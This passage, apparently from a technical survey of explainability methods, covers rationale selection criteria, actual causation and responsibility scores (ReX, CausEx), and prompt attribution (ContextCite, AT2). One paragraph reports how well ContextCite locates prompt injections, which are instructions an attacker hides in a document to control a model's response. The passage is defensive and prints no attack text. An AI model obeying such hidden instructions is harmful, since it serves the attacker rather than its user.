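The annotated beer reviews meet this assumption. Liu and colleagues mention that it fails for a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits, because someone labels each image and then colours it according to the label. The assumption can also fail when earlier labels influence which data people collect next.

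The proof also assumes that every direct cause of the label is in the text. If the annotator can see the brand and gives famous brands higher scores, the path taste ← brand → label stays open after the explainer has selected the smell sentence. The taste sentence then still carries information about the label, so the criterion would favour keeping that sentence even though it does not cause the label. The same could happen if the drinker who wrote the review also scored the beer, since the beer would then be a cause outside the text.

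### From the theorem to a training procedure

An explainer can't observe d-separation, so Liu and colleagues look for screening-off in the data instead:

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X).

They measure departures from this with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero only when two distributions are the same:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The explainer then minimises the average of KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X_Z)), plus the penalty Ω on the size and shape of the selection. Neither distribution is known, so the predictor estimates both. For each batch of reviews, training goes as follows:

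1. The explainer selects a rationale from each review.
2. The predictor makes one prediction from the rationale and another from the full review. Training adjusts the predictor to bring both closer to the true label.
3. Training holds the predictor fixed and adjusts the explainer, so that the prediction from the rationale moves closer to the prediction from the full review.

The table applies the criterion to the beer reviews, with all values in bits. (The last column belongs to a later method.)

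| Selected text | Information about the label | KL divergence from the full text's prediction | KL divergence after removing the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about the bottle | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Taste sentence | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Smell sentence | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Smell and taste sentences | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Whole review | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the original BeerAdvocate reviews, where ratings for different aspects of a beer are highly correlated. With about 10% of the text selected, its rationales for aroma matched the annotators' with an F1 of 65.8, compared with 52.1 for the next best method, FR, in which the two networks share an encoder. The two methods predicted the label almost equally well (87.5% and 87.7% accuracy), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the large difference in their rationales.

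The new method also resisted leakage. When the explainer started with the strongest code, the new method had an F1 of 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR and 8.8 for plain MMI.

The gap was much wider when the encoder was BERT, a pretrained language model. The new method's F1 was 87.1 and FR's was 29.8. This experiment used reviews that Lei and colleagues had filtered to reduce the correlations between aspects, so it is weak evidence of how well the method avoids correlates. With a smaller recurrent network on the same reviews, FR scored slightly higher, at 82.8 against 80.1. The older methods seem to have failed to train properly with BERT, and Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to the training settings.

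### What the theorem leaves open

The last three rows of the table all have a KL divergence of zero. Selecting the whole review satisfies the theorem, since it contains every direct cause and leaves nothing to screen off. The smallest selection that satisfies the theorem is the set of direct causes, but the KL term does not favour it over a larger one, so only the penalty Ω narrows the selection.

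That penalty depends on a target share that the analyst picks, so the analyst partly decides how much context the rationale includes. Annotators marked an average of 15.6% of the text as evidence about smell, so a 10% selection usually has to leave some of it out, and a 30% selection has to add other text. Accordingly, as the share rose from 10% to 30%, the method's precision fell from 84.6 to 46.1 and its recall rose from 53.9 to 87.5.

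The theorem is also about the graph, whereas the KL divergence measures dependence in the data. Relating the two requires the graph-faithfulness assumption, which fails if smell and taste always agree. In that case, selecting only the taste sentence would reduce the divergence to zero.

Near-agreement is also a problem. If the two sentences agreed in 99% of reviews, selecting taste instead of smell would lose only 0.025 bits, compared with 0.333 at the usual 82%. The penalty could easily outweigh that loss if the taste sentence were closer to the target length.

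The criterion does not rule out leakage either. The theorem assumes a fixed set of selected features, but the explainer selects different tokens in each review, and the choice itself can carry information. An explainer that kept a hyphen exactly when the smell sentence was unfavourable would bring the divergence to zero without selecting a word about smell. Since the objective allows this solution, the good result in the leakage experiment must come from how training proceeds.

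### Two criteria with the same best selection

The second and third columns of the table add up to 0.531 in every row. This is no accident. For any selection,

I(Y; X_Z) + average KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X_Z)) = I(Y; X).

The right-hand side does not depend on the selection, so raising the mutual information lowers the divergence by the same amount. Ellinson and colleagues derive the equivalent result that minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. They also note that INVASE (2018) and REAL-x already used the KL divergence to select features.

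MMI and minimum conditional dependence would choose the same text if the probabilities were exact and the penalty were the same. The theorem supports both equally, so it can't explain why one did better in the experiments.

A likelier explanation is that the newer method also trains the predictor on full reviews. The predictor can then learn to use comments on smell while the explainer is still selecting comments on taste, so it can already use the smell sentence when the explainer first selects it. Earlier methods gave the full text to additional networks for a similar reason. Training a plain MMI system's predictor on full reviews in the same way would show how much of the improvement comes from this training.

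### Scoring what remains

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, identify another weakness of the 2023 criterion. It still gives taste a better score than the remark about the bottle, so an explainer that starts with the bottle has a reason to move to taste. Their new criterion scores the text that remains after removing the selection, and looks for the selection whose removal changes the prediction most:

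maximise KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X_−Z)).

The last column of the table gives this score. Removing the taste sentence changes nothing as long as the smell sentence remains, so taste scores zero, like the bottle. Only smell has a positive score on its own.

The equal treatment ends once the explainer has selected smell. Taste is then the best remaining clue to the label, and removing it as well raises the score from 0.333 to 0.531, whereas removing the bottle instead leaves it at 0.333. This criterion therefore favours adding a correlate if the target share leaves room for more text. The 2023 criterion would score taste and the bottle equally at that point.

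The table gives F1 scores on the original beer reviews with about 10% of the text selected.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Feel in the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MMI, as quoted in 2023 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Plain MMI, as reported in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| Minimum conditional dependence (2023) | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Scoring the remaining text (2024) | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The new method did best on all three aspects, but the first two rows matter more for judging the 2023 results. The 2023 paper copied its figures for plain MMI from another paper. Plain MMI does far better in the 2024 figures, and the 2023 method's lead for feel in the mouth shrinks from 29 points to less than 1. The lead for smell remains large, although plain MMI's F1 varied widely between random seeds (standard deviation 21.7), as one would expect if some training runs found the right sentence and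 others got stuck.

The 2024 method also loses one attraction of rationalization, a prediction based only on the rationale. Its predictor trains on full reviews and on the text left after removing the rationale, but never on the rationale alone. Getting a prediction from the rationale alone therefore requires training another predictor.

In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues have the explainer select text that produces a large internal response in the predictor's encoder, rather than using predictions to guide it. Their reasoning is that networks respond weakly to inputs they have not learned to use. With about 15% of the text selected, F1 for appearance was 72.7, against 67.1 for the next best method. For smell, the gap was only about 1 point. But a predictor that had learned to rely on taste would presumably respond strongly to taste, so a large response suggests that the network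 can use the text, not that the text caused the label.

### Causes of the label and causes of the prediction

Minimum conditional dependence is a criterion for finding causes of the label, while certification of exclusion is a guarantee about the prediction, obtained by hiding the rest of the text. If a system with no leakage selects the taste sentence, it bases its prediction on taste, so its explanation is faithful even though taste does not cause the smell label.

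Neither of them explains a classifier that already exists. If a company uses the taste-only classifier, a rationalization system trained on the same labels should select the smell sentence, which would correctly explain the label but not the classifier's output. Liu, Niu and colleagues state that rationalization aims to explain the connection between a text and its label, not the output of a particular model.

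To explain an existing model, one can replace the labels with the model's own outputs. *TEFM* (2026) describes a version of this for a fine-tuned language model, which looks for a small set of features that preserves the model's predictions. Training can't pass gradients back through the language model during this step, so a small classifier learns to imitate it. The selection is therefore only as reliable as the classifier's imitation of the model.

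Two of the theorem's requirements are easier to meet when the model's output replaces the label. For a single prediction, the output does not affect the input, and all of the output's outside causes are in the input. However, if the network responds slightly to nearly every token, as with the 200 warm words, the full set of direct causes is nearly the whole text.

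## Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The earlier classifier returns "positive" whenever a review praises the smell, the taste or both. Its output is "x₁ or x₂", where x₁ is 1 if the sentence about the smell is favourable and x₂ is 1 if the sentence about the taste is favourable. If a review praises both, replacing either sentence alone with a complaint leaves the output positive, because the other sentence is still favourable. The output turns negative only if both sentences are replaced.

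The *but-for test*, which courts use, counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In this example it finds no cause, although the output depends on the review's content. Dyrkolbotn (2017) points out in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the test is hard to fault when it identifies a cause, but that it misses too many causes.

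Theories of *actual causation* are meant to identify the causes that the test misses. They concern what caused one particular outcome ("smoking caused Bill's cancer"), rather than what tends to cause outcomes of that kind ("smoking causes cancer").

### Overdetermination and preemption

In *overdetermination*, two or more causes are present at once, and each is enough by itself to produce the outcome. Dyrkolbotn gives the example of Bob, who dies after Jane and Julie each give him a lethal dose of poison. Neither dose was necessary, but most people would say that both women caused his death.

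In *preemption*, one cause takes effect and stops another from doing so. If Julie had shot Bob before Jane's poison could work, Julie alone would have killed him. Under the but-for test, she would not count as a cause, because the poison would have killed him anyway.

Suppose a classifier checks a review's sentence about smell first and returns "positive" if it is favourable. It checks the sentence about taste only if the one about smell is unfavourable. When a review praises both, the classifier never checks the taste sentence, so that sentence has no effect on the output.

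This two-step classifier gives the same output as the "or" classifier for every review. An analyst who can only edit reviews and observe outputs therefore can't tell overdetermination from preemption. To distinguish them, the analyst needs to see at least one intermediate step. (Researchers have found backups inside trained networks too.)

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causes using structural causal models, and Halpern published a modified definition in 2015. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, restate it as three conditions. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

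- **AC1.** X had the values x, and the outcome happened.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

Holding W fixed is the *contingency*. It stops other variables from compensating for the change to X.

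In the "or" example, changing either the smell sentence or the taste sentence alone fails AC2, whether or not we hold the other fixed. Changing both makes the output negative, so the pair satisfies AC2, and it is minimal because neither sentence is enough alone. The pair is therefore the only actual cause, and each sentence is part of a cause.

For the two-step classifier, let S and T be 1 if the smell and taste sentences are favourable, and let B be 1 if the second check runs and finds praise. The equations are:

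B = (not S) and T, and output = S or B.

When a review praises both smell and taste, S and T are 1 and B is 0. Setting S to 0 while holding B at 0 makes the output negative, so the smell sentence is an actual cause by itself. The taste sentence is not a cause under any contingency. The definition gives different answers for two systems whose outputs always agree. This seems right, because only one of them used the taste sentence.

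### Degrees of responsibility

Before 2015, Halpern and Pearl's definition also allowed contingencies that set other variables to values they did not actually have. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) simplifies that earlier definition for features that do not affect one another. A feature is a cause if there is a set of other features, the *witness*, such that removing any or all of the witness leaves the output unchanged, but removing the feature along with the whole witness changes it.

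The taste sentence is the witness for the smell sentence because removing the taste sentence alone leaves the output positive, while removing both makes it negative. The smell sentence is therefore a cause in its own right, and so is the taste sentence.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a score for how close a feature comes to passing the but-for test. Its *responsibility* is

1/(k + 1),

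where k is the size of the smallest witness. In the "or" example, one other sentence has to change before the output depends on the smell sentence, so k = 1 and each sentence has a responsibility of 1/2. A feature that passes the but-for test has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. A feature that is not a cause scores 0.

The score also helps when many features each have a small influence. If the classifier that returns "positive" for any review with at least 50 warm words receives a review with 200, an analyst would have to replace 150 of them before the output depended on any one of the rest, so each has a responsibility of 1/151. A neutral word has a responsibility of 0, so the score distinguishes the two kinds of word, whereas replacing words one at a time gives 0 for both. Under the modified definition, any 151 of the warm words together form an actual cause, and there are about 10⁴⁷ ways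 to choose them.

The modified definition needs a different formula for responsibility because a cause can contain several features. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is the cause, W is the contingency, and their total size is the smallest that satisfies the definition. The pair of sentences then scores 1/2. Strobel and colleagues count only the contingency, so the same pair would score 1, although both papers cite the same book by Halpern. The formulas give the same score when a cause is a single feature, so the choice between them matters only for larger causes.

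Dyrkolbotn objects that, under the modified definition, whether something is a cause can depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose one full dose of poison kills, and Julie gives Bob a full dose while Jane gives him half a dose. Jane is a cause of his death under the earlier definitions but not under the modified one, because removing Julie's dose alone would have saved him.

Now suppose Julie could have given only a full dose or half a dose. If she gives half, Bob still gets a full dose in total, so he lives only if Julie gives half a dose and Jane gives none. Jane is now part of a cause, although both women did the same things as before.

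In attribution, the choice of baseline plays the role of Julie's alternatives. Suppose a classifier needs one point to return "positive", and a review earns one point for strong praise of the smell and half a point for mild praise of the taste. If the analyst deletes the smell sentence, the output turns negative, so the taste sentence is not part of the cause. If the analyst instead replaces the strong praise of the smell with mild praise, worth half a point, the output turns negative only if the analyst also deletes the taste sentence. So the baseline for smell determines whether taste counts as part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn treats this as a defect in the theory. For attribution, it is at least a reason to report the replacement values of every feature, including those that received no credit.

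### How ReX explains an image

Calculating the exact responsibility of each pixel would mean testing an astronomical number of subsets. ReX, short for Causal Responsibility eXplanations, is a program that approximates a related score and uses it to find a small part of the image that is enough for the model's answer. It needs only the model's outputs and works as follows:

1. ReX records the model's class for the full image and divides the image at random into four rectangles.
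2. It masks every combination of rectangles, replacing their pixels with a fixed value, and runs the model on each result. Apart from the full and blank images, there are 14 combinations.
3. It finds the smallest set of visible rectangles that keeps the original class and needs the rectangle it is scoring. The score is 1 divided by the size of that set. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1, and if the model needs five parts together, each scores 1/5, as Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) explain in *You Only Explain Once*.
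4. It divides the successful rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles work only together, ReX keeps one visible while it divides the other, and then swaps them. It stops when the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four score the same.
5. It repeats the whole procedure, by default from 20 random divisions, and averages the scores into a map.
6. Starting from a blank image, it restores pixels in order of their scores until the model returns the original class.

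The restored pixels form a *minimal sufficient pixel set*, or nearly so. A truly minimal set would contain no pixel that the model could do without, but restoring pixels in a fixed order can leave a few unnecessary ones. (The 2026 paper's printed pseudocode counts masked rectangles instead of visible ones, which would give different scores, but its definition and examples follow the rule in step 3.)

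In one example, a ResNet-50 recognises a bus even though a person stands in front of its middle. After 30 rounds, the map has a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 the main peak is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre is enough for the class "bus", while the front tyre is enough only if a small piece of the rear tyre is also visible.

ReX approximates because exact answers are infeasible to compute for ordinary images. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, so no fast method is expected to work in every case. ReX saves time by assuming that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. An image designed to fool the model could break this assumption, though the paper reports no such failure in practice. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and an explanation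 took about six seconds.

### Enough for the output, or necessary for it

ReX scores are easy to confuse with responsibility as defined in 2004. The table compares the two measures when two features are both present and the baseline is 0. In one column, either feature alone is enough to produce the output, and in the other, the output needs both.

| Method | Either is enough ("or") | Both are necessary ("and") |
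|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 each | 1 each |
| Responsibility (2004) | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| ReX score | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Responsibility measures how much an analyst must remove from the original input before a feature matters, while ReX measures how much the analyst must restore to a blank input. A feature that is enough to produce the output by itself therefore gets the top ReX score, even if removing it from the original input would leave the output unchanged.

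Chockler and colleagues prove that if the model gives the blank image a different class from the original, a set of pixels is minimal and sufficient exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of that difference, under the modified definition. This connects ReX's target to actual causation, but the result concerns the blank image. For the "or" classifier, each sentence alone is a minimal sufficient set, but the actual cause in the original review is the pair. So a minimal sufficient set need not be an actual cause of the classification that someone wants to explain.

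A model's output can be overdetermined within a single image. The ReX map of one starfish photograph has four separate peaks, each containing enough pixels for the model to classify the image as "starfish". Covering one peak would leave three sufficient sets visible, so the model could still give the same answer.

Their result also assumes that the regions are independent. Chockler and colleagues consider this accurate for images, because covering one patch leaves the other pixels unchanged. They accept that the assumption may fail for models that are claimed to learn causal relations between named concepts.

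### How large the sufficient sets are

Chockler and colleagues used ReX to find sufficient sets of pixels for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. These sets covered 3.3% of the image on average. They built sets from other methods' rankings in the same way, by restoring pixels in order. Those sets covered 4.9% for Grad-CAM and 6.5% for LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the image. The comparison favours ReX because ReX searches directly for small sufficient sets.

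In another test, less tied to size, Chockler and colleagues covered parts of objects with black patches that did not change the model's classification. About 97% of the average ReX set lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. But ReX did worse than Grad-CAM on a dataset in which people had outlined the main object: 62% of the ReX set lay inside the outline, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM.

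The value used for masking can change the explanation. In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) extended the method to three-dimensional brain scans and a network that detects strokes. When they masked regions with zeros, the explanations lay near the damaged tissue. When they used patches from a healthy person's scan, the explanations highlighted other parts of the brain, and masking with the average intensity gave no interpretable result. Masking with zeros produced the explanations a doctor would expect, but they aren't necessarily more faithful, since the network may use other regions. The paper shows individual examples and has no large evaluation.

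*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses ReX to compare 15 image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average pixel set ranged from about 5% of the image for ConvNext-V2 Huge and EVA Giant, two of the larger networks, to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. Different types of network also tended to use different pixels. The overlap between the best models of each type averaged between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

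A small sufficient set does not show that the network made no use of the rest of the image, since one image can have several sufficient sets. Kelly and colleagues suggest that small sets may be a sign of overfitting, but they also note that nearly every masked image is unlike anything in the training data. A network that handles masking well will give the same answer when most of the image is missing, and so have a small set, even if it uses much more of a complete photograph.

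When a network's label was wrong, the sets were larger by an average of 2.6% of the image's area, after allowing for differences in accuracy between networks. The difference is statistically clear but too small to identify many individual errors. In one error, the best networks of each type all labelled a grey fox as a hyena, and none of their sets included the fox's black-striped tail, which people use to recognise the species. The tail may still have affected the networks' outputs, because a set that is sufficient for "hyena" is unlikely to include the best evidence for "fox".

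### Causes among dependent features

The assumption that features are independent is harder to defend for a table, where one column may describe something that affects another. Strobel and colleagues developed CausEx for this case. The user supplies a structural causal model of the features, and CausEx combines it with the trained network to find every minimal actual cause of an output.

Their main example is a network that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. It uses five features, each either true or false: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and having a guarantor. In the causal model:

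- High income leads to high expenses.
- High expenses without a high income lead to negative cashflow.
- Negative cashflow without a guarantor leads to unsecured exposure.

Each of these rules has an outside factor that can reverse its result. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The outside factors have therefore reversed the results of the last two rules. These factors stay the same throughout the search. The network gives a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats any score of at least 0.5 as high risk.

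For each candidate cause, CausEx changes the features in it. It then either holds each other feature at its actual value or lets it follow its rule. Two features turn out to be causes by themselves:

- **High expenses.** Changing this feature to false leaves the other four as they were, and the score falls to 0.41. No contingency is necessary, so the responsibility is 1.
- **Negative cashflow.** Changing this feature to false makes unsecured exposure true, because the outside factor still reverses the rule, and the applicant stays high risk. If CausEx also holds unsecured exposure at false, the score falls below 0.5. The contingency contains one feature, so the responsibility is 1/2.

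Ignoring the links between features can hide a cause as well as add one. A different applicant in the same example has neither a high income nor negative cashflow, but has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. Her lack of a high income is an actual cause of her classification by itself, because changing it also lowers her expenses in the model, and the two changes together make her low risk. If the features were independent, every cause would contain at least two of them.

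### Searching without testing every combination

There are 211 combinations of a candidate cause and a contingency for five features, and about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28. CausEx avoids testing most of them individually by handling many at once. It leaves open whether some features stay fixed or follow their rules, and computes the range of values each of those features could take. It then passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to get lower and upper bounds on the score.

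If the lower bound is at least 0.5, no combination in the group can make the applicant low risk, so CausEx discards the group. If the upper bound is below 0.5, every combination makes her low risk, so the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, CausEx splits the group in two by settling one undecided feature each way, then calculates new bounds for both groups.

For the first applicant's income, the bounds start at 0.08 and 1.00, which are too far apart to show whether income is a cause by itself. After CausEx splits the group on cashflow and then on expenses, all four resulting groups stay in the high-risk range, so income is not a cause by itself. CausEx tests small candidates before large ones and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, so each cause it reports is minimal.

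Strobel and colleagues tested CausEx on randomly generated causal models, with networks trained on the models' data. With 28 variables, it finished every run within the 180-second limit, in a median of 34.5 seconds. It ran out of time in a third of runs with 30 variables and in all runs with 34. Network size made little difference, at least with ten variables. Testing every combination directly worked for up to 20 variables but never finished in time with 22 or more.

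Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. A change counted only if it moved the output by more than 0.3, so "none" means that no combination of changes had that large an effect. About 41% of the causes contained more than eight variables, which is too many to be useful to a person.

### A case study with food-assistance records

Strobel and colleagues also applied CausEx to the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. They trained a network to flag households for which a review would probably find an error in the original benefit decision. Ten of its 20 features are basic facts, such as whether the household has an elderly member, and the other ten follow from these by rules in the federal regulations. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" is true if either of two basic facts is true.

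The flagged households in the test data had only 11 different combinations of features. CausEx found a median of 23 minimal causes for each when it followed the regulations, and 50 when it treated the features as independent. Strobel and colleagues checked the 1,118 causes from the independent version against the regulations. Once they let the derived features update, 14.9% of the causes no longer changed the network's decision, and the paper calls these spurious. Another 14.8% exactly matched a cause from the version that followed the regulations. The remaining causes, about 70%, still changed the decision but contained more features than necessary.

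The "spurious" causes are correct if someone edits only the listed columns, but incorrect if the household's circumstances themselves were different. For these records, the second case is usually the sensible one to consider, because the combined column can't stay true on account of an elderly member the household no longer has.

The percentages come from one network and one simplified set of rules, which leaves out income deductions and state waivers. The network was also a weak predictor, right 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Its low accuracy doesn't affect whether CausEx found the causes of the network's decisions, but those causes explain little about why caseworkers make errors.

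### What the user has to supply

For the food-assistance records, the regulations provided most of the causal model. A bank would have to write the equations itself or learn them from data, but observed frequencies often don't determine even the direction of an arrow in the causal graph. Even with a correct graph, the bank would still need the exact equations, because CausEx depends on them.

In the loan example, changing the equations can change a feature's degree of responsibility even if the graph and the applicant's features stay the same. Under the current equations, ending the applicant's negative cashflow gives her unsecured exposure, which few bankers would expect. If the outside factor could only prevent unsecured exposure, not create it, ending the negative cashflow would be enough to make her low risk, and the responsibility of negative cashflow would rise from 1/2 to 1.

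CausEx also requires every feature to be true or false. A bank using it has to choose what income counts as "high", and an applicant can't learn from the explanation how much more income would have been enough. Strobel and colleagues say that extending the guarantee to continuous variables would require specifying which changes count and what makes a cause minimal.

Even with a perfect causal model, an output can have several correct causes, and someone has to decide which to report. A loan applicant may need only one cause that she can act on, and CausEx lets the user restrict the search to chosen features. An auditor needs the full list, because if high expenses and the applicant's neighbourhood were each a minimal cause of a refusal, a lender could truthfully report only the expenses.

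## Attribution over long prompts and generated text

An exact search for causes, like CausEx's, is too slow for more than about 30 features. A language model's prompt can contain hundreds of sentences, and each word the model generates affects the words after it. Attribution methods for language models therefore estimate effects from a limited number of runs. The analyst also has to decide which part of the output to explain.

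### Deleting random parts of the prompt

Suppose a user gives a model a long article and asks a question about it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences in the article that caused the model to make a particular statement in its answer. These sentences don't have to support the statement. If the model misreads a date and gets someone's age wrong, nothing in the article supports the answer, but the sentence with the date caused it. If the model learned a fact in training, the article may support the answer without having affected it.

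ContextCite works as follows:

1. It deletes sentences from the article at random, each with a probability of one half.
2. It runs the model on the shortened article and records the probability p that the model gives to the original statement.
3. It converts p to a *logit*, log(p / (1 − p)). Logits have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to predict with a linear model.
4. It repeats these steps, often only 32 times in total.
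5. It fits a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present:

logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score.

The fit uses the *LASSO*, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Without the penalty, and with unlimited deletions, a sentence's weight would be the average change in the logit when that sentence is added to a random selection of the others. A Shapley value also averages such changes, but it gives equal weight to each selection size, whereas ContextCite mostly samples selections of about half the article. Deleting ContextCite's top sentences lowered the probability of the statement more than deleting those chosen by Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, especially when both methods had few runs.

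In one example, Llama-3-8B used a 98-sentence article to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear model fitted to 32 deletions predicted the results well.

Thirty-two runs can be enough for 98 sentences because the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number. To check that few sentences usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose deletion changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The count was usually small, even for long articles.

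The evaluation of ContextCite used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with average context lengths of 32 to 166 sentences. One test deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls. The other computes the *linear datamodeling score*, which is the rank correlation between the actual effects of random deletions and the effects predicted from the scores. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, sentence similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Both tests delete sentences, as ContextCite does to learn its scores, so they measure how well it predicts the effects of deletion but not whether deletion is the right comparison.

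Deleting a sentence can change what other sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Words depend on each other more than sentences do, and ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when it scored single words.

The method takes about 32 times as much compute as producing the answer, but it can do the runs in parallel and reuse them to explain every statement in the answer.

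One use of attribution is to find *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time for both handwritten and computer-optimised attacks, but their detailed results vary more. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the attack first in 90% of 20 handwritten cases and 85% of about 20 optimised ones. On Llama-3-8B, it did so in 90 of 91 optimised cases.

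One of ContextCite's apparent failures was probably a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article that contained an optimised attack, and ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the attack. The model also refused to summarise the article without the attack.

### What sparsity does to small effects

The penalty that lets ContextCite work with few runs also removes diffuse influence. Suppose an article has 401 sentences. One of them adds 1 to the logit of the answer, and each of the other 400 adds 0.01, perhaps because the whole article has a gloomy tone. Together the 400 sentences add 4. (This example and its arithmetic come from no published source.)

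ContextCite uses the LASSO from scikit-learn, a Python library, with a penalty of λ = 0.01. For n runs, this minimises

(1/2n) × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

A column that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a variance of 1/4. With enough random deletions, the columns are almost uncorrelated, so the LASSO can choose each weight separately. For a sentence with a true effect of β, it minimises

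(1/8)(w − β)² + λ|w|.

The best weight is β − 4λ if β is greater than 4λ, and zero for smaller positive effects. With λ = 0.01, the cut-off is 0.04, so the strong sentence gets a score of 0.96 and each of the other 400 gets zero. With only 32 runs, a few of the 400 would get nonzero scores by chance.

The cut-off depends on how the software scales its data. If it first rescales the columns to a variance of 1, the cut-off is 0.02 and the strong sentence scores 0.98. If it also divides the logit by the number of tokens in the statement, the cut-off grows by that factor. For a 20-token statement, the cut-off would be 0.4 and the strong sentence would score 0.6. The 400 small effects disappear in every case.

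The usual tests would barely reveal the loss. A random deletion keeps 200 of the 400 weak sentences, give or take 10, so their combined contribution stays close to 2 and the linear model includes it in the constant b. The model's predictions would still have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the actual effects of random deletions. But deleting the whole article would lower the logit by 5, and the scores predict a drop of only 0.96.

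Counting the sentences that individually matter would not reveal this either, since removing any one of the 400 changes the probability by at most 1%. So the evidence that most statements depend on a few sentences does not show how often they also depend slightly on many.

An analyst can check for this with one more run, comparing the sum of the scores with the effect of removing the whole article. If the two differ greatly, it may help to score larger parts. If the article has 20 paragraphs of 20 weak sentences each, every paragraph has an effect of 0.2 and gets a score of 0.16. The paragraph scores recover 3.2 of the missing 4, but they no longer distinguish the sentences within a paragraph.

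### Learning to attribute from attention

Language models pass information between tokens through *attention heads*. When a model produces a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to what the head passes on. Averaging these weights over all heads to attribute an answer takes little extra compute, because the model already calculates them. But this method is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, it performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini.

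Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use deletions to learn which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2, gives source i the score

wᵢ = Σ θₕ aₕᵢ,

where aₕᵢ is the attention that head h pays to the source while the model writes the statement, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. AT2 chooses the coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of random deletions across many examples.

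In one example, a report of an American football game mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest. One attention head attends most to these three numbers, and two others attend to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging attention across the heads would count all three equally.

Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, attributing a new answer took less than half the time of a single run. AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as a linear model fitted to many deletions from the same prompt. It did nearly as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on examples of the test task.

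AT2 computes its scores without a penalty that removes small effects, so it could in principle give all 400 gloomy sentences nonzero scores. But it is trained only to maximize the correlation between predicted and actual effects, which stays the same if every score is multiplied by ten. The scores can therefore show that one sentence mattered twice as much as another, but not that it added 1 to the logit. They are also predictions learned from other prompts, since AT2 never deletes anything from the prompt it explains. For an important case, an analyst could use AT2 to choose candidate sentences and then delete them to measure their effects.

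### Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, without deleting any of it. A *gradient* lists the slope of the output with respect to each input. One backward calculation through the network gives all the slopes, but the slopes at a given input can be misleading. Suppose a classifier's score rises steadily with the amount of praise in a review until the score reaches 1, then stays there. For a review with more praise than that, the slope is zero even though the praise produced the whole score.

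*Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

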